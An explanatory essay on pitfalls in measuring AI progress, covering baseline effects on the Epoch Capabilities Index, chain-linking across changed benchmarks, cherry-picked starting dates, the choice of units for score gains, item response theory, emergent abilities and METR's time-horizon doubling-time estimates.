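Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI also shows that the apparent collapse in the yearly gain came from a change in the baseline. The frontier was 0.1 points below the line on both December 16 and December 17, 2025, so progress stayed on trend. On December 16, 2024, the record was 4.3 points below the line, and the next day o1 raised it to 1.7 points above. The 12-month gain therefore fell from 18.4 points, which was above the trend of about 14, to 12.4, which was below it. Epoch AI fitted the line later,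 using models released up to June 2026, so an analyst at the time would have drawn a slightly different one.

### Chain-linking when the contents change

A price index must also cope with changes in what people buy. Eurostat's *HICP methodology* (2023) describes how the European Union's statistical office does this. National statisticians update the weights of the products every year, and new countries sometimes join the euro area. If Eurostat simply compared the new basket with the old one, the switch itself would look like inflation. Instead, it measures price changes within the new basket since December and attaches them to the level that the old index had reached in December:

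index(t) = index(December) × new basket(t) / new basket(December)

Chain-linking, which measures growth only between results on the same tasks, would suit an AI benchmark whose tasks change midway. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 40 minutes on the old tasks and 50 minutes on the new ones, and a later model, tested only on the new tasks, reaches 200 minutes. Dividing 200 by 40 gives growth of 5x, but that includes a 1.25x increase from the change of tasks. The chain-linked growth is 200 / 50, or 4x, which puts the later model's horizon at 160 minutes on the old scale.

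Linking two versions of a benchmark requires at least one model tested on both. Without one, an analyst might treat the best model on the old tasks as equal to the best model on the new tasks. That would attribute the whole difference between their scores to the tasks and record no progress between the two models. Eurostat tells countries to avoid the equivalent shortcut in price statistics, "automatic linking", in which a statistician attributes the whole price difference between an old product and its replacement to quality.

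Even a proper link can introduce an error. In *Chain linking over December and methodological changes in the HICP*, Dietrich, Eiglsperger and colleagues (2021) warn that linking can cause significant distortions when a new price series has a very different profile in December, the month of the link. A similar error can occur in AI if the linking model happens to be unusually good at the new tasks. If the model in the example had scored 60 minutes on them instead of 50, every later result on the old scale would be 17% too low. Using several linking models would reduce this risk. Multiplying by a ratio makes sense only for quantities such as hours or compute. On the ECI, the analyst would add a constant instead, and neither method works well for percentages of correct answers.

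Re-estimating the whole history is the usual alternative to chain-linking, and it can change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger task set, reports both old and new estimates. The doubling time since 2019 barely moved, from 195.8 days to 196.5, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6x to 6.9x. A reader comparing the old and new figures since 2023 might conclude that AI progress had sped up, when METR had changed the tasks.

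Correcting a method can have the same effect if it changes some models' results more than others'. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modeling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the latest model's horizon falls by 20% and that of the first model in the window doesn't change, a doubling time of 131 days becomes about 139 days over a two-year window and about 170 days over a six-month window.

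The ECI changes whenever Epoch AI adds scores, because only its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have fixed values. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an earlier version of the index, in which Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.03. In the September 2026 data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 and GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead at 153.31. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, but mixing versions would still bias a growth rate. Claude Fable 5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 9.4 points when both scores come from the newer version, but by 8.5 when Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from the older one.

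### Choosing the start after seeing the data

The problem is worse when someone picks the starting point for the trend it produces than when a rule sets it. A well-known example is the global warming "pause", which many people measured from 1998. That year was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and starting from such a high value made the trend over the following years look almost flat. Risbey (2018) counts more than two hundred articles in the climate literature that discuss a pause or "hiatus".

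Some of this work used later starting dates but made the same kind of mistake. In *Global temperature evolution*, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) examined a claim that the world warmed significantly more slowly from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. In HadCRUT4, a major temperature record, warming did fall from 0.017°C a year to 0.003°C. If the underlying trend had stayed constant, a randomly chosen 14-year period would have less than a 2% chance of showing so little warming. For another record, NASA's GISTEMP, the chance is less than 10%.

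But researchers singled out the period because its trend was low, so the relevant probability is that of finding at least one period with such a low trend somewhere in the record. The paper compares this with rolling two dice. A pair of ones on a single roll is fairly good evidence that the dice are loaded, since fair dice produce it once in 36 rolls. But fair dice have a 64% chance of producing at least one pair of ones in 36 rolls, so finding one somewhere in that many rolls is no evidence of loading.

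To correct for the selection, Rahmstorf and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial 43-year temperature records, each combining the 1972–2000 trend with random noise that matched that period's year-to-year variability. They then counted the records that contained any 14-year stretch with warming as slow as that of 2001–2014.

| Temperature record | Chance for one random period | Chance of at least one such period in the record |
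|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | Below 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | Below 10% | 73% |

A slowdown that had looked significant was thus quite likely to occur under steady warming. The true probability is even higher, because the paper treated the 14-year length as given, although researchers had also chosen it after seeing the data. The paper also found no statistical evidence of acceleration in the record-hot years from 2014 to 2016. As it acknowledges, noise could have hidden small changes in the trend.

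People can also cherry-pick the starting point of an AI trend, where there are fewer data points. A trend that ends at Claude Fable 5 could start at any of the twelve earlier records that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Starting at GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, gives 18.4 points a year, while starting at GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, gives 6.0. Someone could honestly call either one the latest trend, but the two support opposite headlines.

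To apply the same correction here, an analyst would simulate a frontier with steady growth, realistic measurement error and irregular releases, then search each simulated series for its most extreme starting date, as with the real one. If these simulations often produce a stretch as fast as the real 18.4 points a year, the real stretch is not evidence of acceleration. The same test applies to the choice of a breakpoint. Analysts can avoid this selection problem by fixing the starting date in advance, or by testing a date found in old data on models released afterwards. METR publishes several starting years side by side, which doesn't correct for selection but lets readers see how much the choice matters.

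### The previous model as a baseline

Comparisons between models also have a starting point, which is the reference model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people thought it was a small step. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it "an incremental step in benchmarks". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* compared it with o3 and reported, for instance, that it scored 88% on a code-editing test, with a third fewer errors.

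On the ECI, GPT-5 is 2.9 points above o3 and 23.8 points above GPT-4. When GPT-5 was released, o3 was 113 days old and GPT-4 was 877 days old, so the gains come to 9.5 and 9.9 points a year, almost the same pace. The close match is partly luck, since the uncertainty in o3's score alone would allow anything from about 5 to 15 points a year for the gain from o3.

In 2025, Epoch AI compared GPT-5's advance on GPT-4 with GPT-4's advance on GPT-3. The time horizon grew 25x in the later step and 36x in the earlier one, and Epoch AI judged both consistent with the long-term trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which used slightly different figures, reported signs of a relative slowdown but noted that the later step took 29 months and the earlier one 34. Over those periods, Epoch AI's figures work out to 3.8x a year for the later step and 3.5x for the earlier one, so the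 later growth was slightly faster.

Benchmark scores are harder to compare across these generations. A *New Scientist* journalist who thought progress was slowing pointed to MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain, because only 14 points remained. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, Obsolete found that scores rose from 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, to 65% for GPT-5.

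Epoch AI dealt with the ceiling by using different tests for each step, favoring widely cited ones on which the older model had struggled. This captures how dramatic each advance seemed at the time, but it also selects for low baselines, which leave room for large gains. Its figures for GPT-5 may understate the gain on three of the tests, because Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions instead. The time-horizon comparison seems the better guide to pace because it applies the same measure to all three generations.

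Obsolete argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but compared GPT-4 with much older technology. That is a fair objection to claims that progress had slowed. But someone deciding which model to buy should compare GPT-5 with the best alternative on sale, so the relevant figure for them is its 2.9-point gain over o3. Frequent releases make this gap small even when progress is steady. At 10 points a year, a model released four months after its predecessor gains about 3 points, and one released after 29 months gains 24. Frequent releases would also make gains look small under a safety policy that compares each new model with the last one.

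## Should a rise in a benchmark score be counted in points, in percent or in errors removed?

GPT-5 couldn't repeat GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU because no score can pass 100%. That ceiling distorts every unit people use to report benchmark gains, though not always in the same direction. The choice of unit can therefore change which of two gains looks larger, or whether progress seems to be speeding up.

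The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

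FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of the same name scored 97.6%.

The table compares the two rises in score. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 41.3% means odds of 0.70.

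| Unit | Formula, for a rise from p to q | Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 41.3% | FrontierMath Tier 4, 5% to 97.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point change | q − p | 38.8 points | 92.6 points |
| Growth factor | q / p | 16.5x | 19.5x |
| Share of failures removed | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 40% | 97% |
| Change in odds | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 27x | 770x |

The two scores grew by similar factors, but GPT-6 Astra fails on almost none of the mathematics problems, while Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the freelance projects. The growth factor doesn't show this difference because its maximum depends on the starting score. A score that starts at 5% can grow at most 20x, and one that starts at 2.5% can grow at most 40x.

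The FrontierMath figures are less precise than they look. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) puts the July 2025 record at 6.3%, which would lower the growth factor to 15.5x and the change in odds to about 600x. Epoch AI also corrected many of the benchmark's math problems between the two dates.

### Percent growth flatters low scores

A given gain in points is a larger percentage of a smaller starting score, and very low scores rest on very few successes. The 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index was six projects out of 240. With one more success, the growth factor from that score to Fable 5.2's would have been 14x, and with one fewer it would have been 20x. In both cases, the gain would have been between 38 and 40 points.

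Percent growth suits the question of how much usable work an agent delivers. Out of 1,000 similar projects, the best agent of October 2025 would have completed about 25 and Fable 5.2 about 413, or about sixteen times as many. That doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is sixteen times as capable, or that it would be worth sixteen times as much to a client, who has to check all 1,000 results either way.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the unit. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the index around June 2026. The Center for AI Safety described the rise to that score as more than a quadrupling, and the score did grow 6.3x, from 2.5%. But the failure rate fell only 14%, from 97.5% to 84.2%. The monthly rates below assume that the periods before and after Fable 5 lasted eight and five months.

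| Monthly rate | 2.5% to 15.8% | 15.8% to 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Percent growth in the score | 26% | 21% |
| Percent fall in failures | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Measured in percent, progress slowed, but it sped up in points and in failures removed, and held steady in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks, so some of the progress came from that rather than from better models.

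### Why point gains shrink near the ceiling

Benchmark questions differ in difficulty. When a model answers about half of them correctly, many of the rest are only slightly too hard for it, so a modest improvement raises the score a lot. The same improvement adds little at 95%, where only a few hard questions are left, or at 5%, where most questions are still far too hard.

A log-odds scale stretches both ends of the range, so a point gained near 0% or 100% counts for more than a point gained near 50%. A rise of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. That takes a score from 5% to 12.5% (7.5 points), from 50% to 73% (23 points) or from 95% to 98% (3 points).

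Yearly point gains are a popular way to report progress. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, for gains of 48.9 points on GPQA and 67.3 points on SWE-bench from 2023 to 2024. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench is the larger set of software repair tasks from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn.

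| Unit | GPQA, 38.8% to 87.7% | SWE-bench, 4.4% to 71.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Point change | 48.9 points | 67.3 points |
| Growth factor | 2.3x | 16x |
| Share of failures removed | 80% | 70% |
| Change in odds | 11x | 55x |

SWE-bench shows the largest gain in every unit except failures removed. But its 67-point gain would have been impossible on GPQA, where only 61 points remained. Changing the unit also doesn't correct an inaccurate score, and Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated SWE-bench results severalfold.

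Failures removed is usually the fairer unit near the top of the scale, especially if someone has to catch each failure or pay for it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra scored 97.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%. That is a gain of 14.6 points, or 18%, but neither figure shows that the failure rate fell by six-sevenths. At low scores, counting failures removed understates progress. A model that goes from completing one task in a thousand to one in ten has removed only 10% of its failures.

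Log-odds treat successes and failures symmetrically, which makes them the best of these units for following one test over most of its range, but they become unstable near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI keeps two of the 43 Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the other 41, so Astra's 97.6% means that it missed one. A second miss would have cut the change in odds since July 2025 from 770x to 370x. With no misses, the change would be infinite. 量子位 points out that different models have now, between them, solved every problem in the tier. Epoch AI avoids the extremes in its indexes for single fields, such as software engineering, by requiring at least two scores between 5% and 95% for each model.

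### Guessing and wrong answer keys

The floor that guessing sets and the ceiling that faulty questions lower also distort these units. For an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, Epoch AI corrects for both limits with the formula

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

and counts anything below the guessing score as zero.

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Adjusting for guessing gives scores of 18.4% and 83.6%, which raises the growth factor from 2.3x to 4.5x. The share of failures removed is still 80%, because the adjustment multiplies both failure rates by the same factor. In general, the floor (the score from guessing) affects the growth factor but not the share of failures removed, and the ceiling (the highest achievable score) does the reverse. The change in odds depends on both.

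Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 6.5% of MMLU's questions. If each error causes a correct answer to count as wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5%. GPT-4, which scored 86%, would then have had 7.5 points left to gain rather than 14. A successor that scored 90% would have removed 29% of GPT-4's errors measured against a maximum of 100%, but 53% measured against 93.5%.

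Faulty questions can greatly lower the highest score a model can reach. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revision a month later, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected or removed faulty problems, which made up 42% of the total. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

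Models had lost credit for correct work because of some of the faults. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one public problem contained a wording error and that several models had correctly solved the problem as written.

The errors make the 5% score from July 2025 hard to compare with the 97.6% score from September 2026. If correct answers were marked wrong on a third of the old Tier 4 problems, a perfect model would have scored about 67%, and the 5% would correspond to 7.5% on a set without errors. The score would then have grown 13x over the 14 months instead of 19.5x, and the odds of a correct answer would have grown about 500x instead of 770x.

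The correction affects later comparisons more. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which would be equivalent to about 57% on the corrected set. Up to 19 of the 60 points between that score and Astra's would then come from the correction. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI reports both scores on the corrected set.

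### How item response theory puts many tests on one scale

Even a good test soon stops being useful for measuring trends. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and a longer record has to join several of them. Psychologists who design exams face a similar problem when different people answer different questions. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its two-parameter form, the chance P that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

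P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. This is the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, except that the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds, so on any one test, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds. They don't produce equal gains in points or percent.

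Gains on different tests are still not comparable, because the tests' slopes differ. Log-odds rose by 6.6 on FrontierMath Tier 4 and by 3.3 on the Remote Labor Index, but this doesn't mean AI improved twice as much at mathematics as at freelance work. In the following invented example, a model's ability rises from 145 to 160, and the measured gain differs greatly between two tests.

| | Test A: slope 0.30, difficulty 140 | Test B: slope 0.15, difficulty 160 |
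|---|---|---|
| Score before | 81.8% | 9.5% |
| Score after | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| Point change | 18 points | 40 points |
| Growth factor | 1.2x | 5.2x |
| Share of failures removed | 99% | 45% |
| Rise in log-odds | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| Rise in log-odds divided by slope | 15 | 15 |

Dividing by the slope recovers the true gain from either test. To find the slopes and difficulties, analysts need models that have taken more than one test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. Its ability is 2.2 above the old test's difficulty and 2.2 below the new one's, so the new test is 4.4 harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test must be 2.2 better than the first. The formula predicts that it would score about 99% on the old test, without anyone having to run it.

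Real scores never fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the best match, as it does for the ECI. Epoch AI built a mathematics index in the same way, question by question. It added a penalty for extreme slopes, then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, as on the ECI.

The ECI is an interval scale, so differences between its scores are meaningful but percentages are not. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166. That is 16 points above GPT-5, but calling it "11% higher" would be meaningless.

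A rate such as "15 points a year" depends on the size of the unit but not on where zero is set. If the ECI put GPT-5 at 230 instead of 150 and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the same progress would be 75 points a year. Epoch AI accordingly warns that the absolute slope of the ECI means nothing by itself. The rate becomes informative when compared with another from the same index. Fifteen points a year is 50% faster than ten points a year, and it equals three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 every year. Both comparisons would hold in any unit.

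### Does general capability have a usable y-axis?

Some critics reject even that comparison because they think no existing measure of general AI capability has a good y-axis. If they are right, words such as "linear" and "accelerating" describe the method of measurement as much as the models.

Part of their case concerns the S-shaped curve. Under the formula, moving from 27% to 50% on a test with a slope of 1 counts as one unit of ability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. The later gain counts as twice as large only because of the choice of curve. The formula also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness, although one test may consist of chess puzzles and another of software repairs. Without that assumption, the model can rank abilities but can't measure the distances between them.

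Benchmark designers write tests that separate the best current models from one another, so the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks since 2024 involve long chains of reasoning, and companies began training models to reason at length around the same time. These models' scores on such tests may rise by more than their general ability, so an index built from these tests could show acceleration even if the underlying pace were constant.

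A single axis also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering, so adding more coding tests could reverse the overall order. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI, and calls a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable".

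Even a perfect scale of test-taking ability would measure how well a model answers mathematics questions, which is different from how good it is at mathematics. The time horizon has no ceiling, but it doesn't solve this problem. Each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, yet corresponds to only about five points on the ECI. Nobody has shown which of the two scales better reflects the growth of capability itself.

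Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It still defends comparing slopes, because a ruler marked in an unfamiliar unit can show that one line is twice as long as another.

The ruler analogy works only if the unit stays the same along the whole ruler. That assumption is reasonable for adjoining periods that share most of their benchmarks, but much weaker over several years, as benchmarks are replaced. Since another curve would leave the chart's overall shape intact, only a large drift in the unit could explain away a doubling of the slope, whereas a change of 10% or 20% could easily be an artifact.

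Analysts can test for such artifacts by refitting the index with other curves, or with only the benchmarks that existed before a suspected change in pace. If the change disappears, the scale probably caused it. If it remains, critics can still argue that all the versions share a distortion, but they would need to explain more specifically what it is.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

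A dispute over "emergent abilities" had already raised the question of whether the pattern came from the models or from the measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well, often with an abrupt jump in between. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. This worried AI safety researchers and others concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

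The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Models produce text in small units called tokens, and an exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a ten-token answer is right with probability p^10.

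| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left-hand column looks like a long stretch of nothing followed by a sudden rise in the right-hand one.

Schaeffer and his coauthors tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but when the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens separated them from the correct one, improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance, by a margin too small for a smaller test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. The researchers also produced artificial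 "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh metric.

Later work widely accepted that the metric can create a jump, but not that it creates all of them. Wei replied that for many tasks people want an exact answer, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. It reported that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under smooth metrics.

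But a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and other colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, shows that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even when the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly. The score depends on how likely the model finds the right answer compared with a few specific wrong ones, and the probabilities of those wrong answers fluctuate as models grow.

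The arithmetic applies to the Remote Labor Index, where a project either passes or fails. Suppose that a project takes 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A pass rate of 2.5% then implies that the agent gets each step right 83% of the time, and a pass rate of 41.3% implies 96%. The same 13 months of progress is either a 16.5x rise in finished projects or a 13-point rise in reliability per step. The rise in finished projects matters to clients because that is what they pay for, but reliability per step is more useful to a forecaster because it was already changing while the pass rate was still close to zero.

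## Why do estimates of the time-horizon doubling time differ?

A time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids the ceiling that distorts benchmark scores. Published doubling times on software tasks still range from about 70 days to about seven months, which means the time horizon grows between 37x and 3.3x a year. Most of that gap comes from which models and tasks the analysts include, and less from their statistical methods.

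### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, starts its calculation with how long people take to complete tasks. The tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a stock-trading program, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

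Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a numerical score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. It then fits this curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve the ECI also uses. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Item response theory would estimate each task's difficulty from the AI results, but METR uses the time the task takes humans.

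The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, which is 193 days per doubling. The line fitted to all the models gives a longer doubling time of 207 days, partly because o3 lies above the line. The first version of METR's paper, which came out before o3, gave 212 days.

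METR calculates a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time by repeating its calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts. This is much narrower than the interval for any single model's horizon, because the models share most of their errors. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time barely changes. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would still be 207 days, but a forecast of when AI reaches a given horizon would be too early by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months.

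### Published doubling times

The most recent figure comes from METR's November 2026 update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table compares this rate with METR's earlier estimates. The last column shows the horizon each rate would give after one year, starting from the 320 minutes (5.3 hours) that Claude Opus 4.5 had in November 2025 on METR's larger task set.

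| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth a year | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x | 18 hours |
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2024 | 143 days | 5.9x | 31 hours |
| METR, January 2026, 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| METR, January 2026, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 25 hours |
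| METR, January 2026, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 55 hours |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 93 hours |
| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10x | 54 hours |

After one year, the highest projection is five times the lowest. The projected date for reaching a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month, ranges from February 2027 at the fastest rate in the table to September 2028 at the slowest.

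The trends' projections for November 2026 can be roughly checked. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is more than twice what the seven-month trend projected and less than half what the 89-day trend projected. "About a working week" is too imprecise, and the new task set too different, to choose among the rates between those two.

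Forecasters who relied on the long trend have already underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

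### Where the line starts and ends

On METR's larger task set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out those eight months of almost no growth, which is a large part of why the estimated doubling time falls from 131 days to 89.

The estimate also depends on where the data window ends. On the same 170 tasks, models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days, but adding the models of 2025 cut it to 109. A single year has only a handful of frontier models, so its rate is especially unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Its figure for 2024 is six weeks longer than that of Kwa and colleagues.

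Running the fast trend backward gives an estimate of when the speed-up began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At one doubling every 89 days, the trend would have been at GPT-4's horizon of 3.6 minutes around the beginning of March 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about six months after the faster trend seems to have begun. This estimate rests on very few models, but it counts against the idea that reasoning models alone caused the speed-up.

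### Changing the tasks

Estimates of the doubling time depend partly on the tasks used to test the models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimated time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The trend line became steeper because the early estimates fell and the later ones rose. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days with the old estimates and 151 days with the new ones. The new trend line also covers fewer models, 14 instead of 33.

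METR described progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new task set, which is about how much the doubling time fell. The log growth rate rose by 26% and the yearly growth factor by 50%, so the size of the revision depends on the unit. The confidence intervals for the doubling time overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days for the old set and 107 to 161 for the new one. But those intervals show how much each estimate could vary with an entirely fresh set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks.

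Other benchmarks give a wider range of doubling times. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspect the figure is this low partly because SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long each repair would take someone who knew the code well. Those estimates may be too short for an outside contractor, especially on the easier repairs. If so, the early models, which could do only easy repairs, got horizons that were too short, which made later growth look too fast.

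In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly. Across the nine benchmarks in its July 2025 comparison, the median doubling time was about four months, with a range from 2.5 months (28x growth a year) to 17 months (1.6x a year). In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors says that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

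METR's supporters cite the agreement between benchmarks as evidence that the trend is general. A critic of the time-horizon chart replies on Transformer, an AI news site, that the benchmarks aren't independent, because many use guessed human times, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. This is a strong reason not to count the nine results as separate confirmations. It explains the growth itself less well, because a shared flaw would have to get steadily worse over time to produce an exponential trend.

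Work inside AI companies may be a harder test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks with horizons derived from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short window, and Naam compares the internal data with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurements of those models.

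### Is every tenfold rise the same size?

A doubling time counts every doubling as equal progress, but a doubling may take more skill at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they required never to fall. They let the difficulty of individual tasks vary around the curve and fitted the curve to all the models together. The result is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one.

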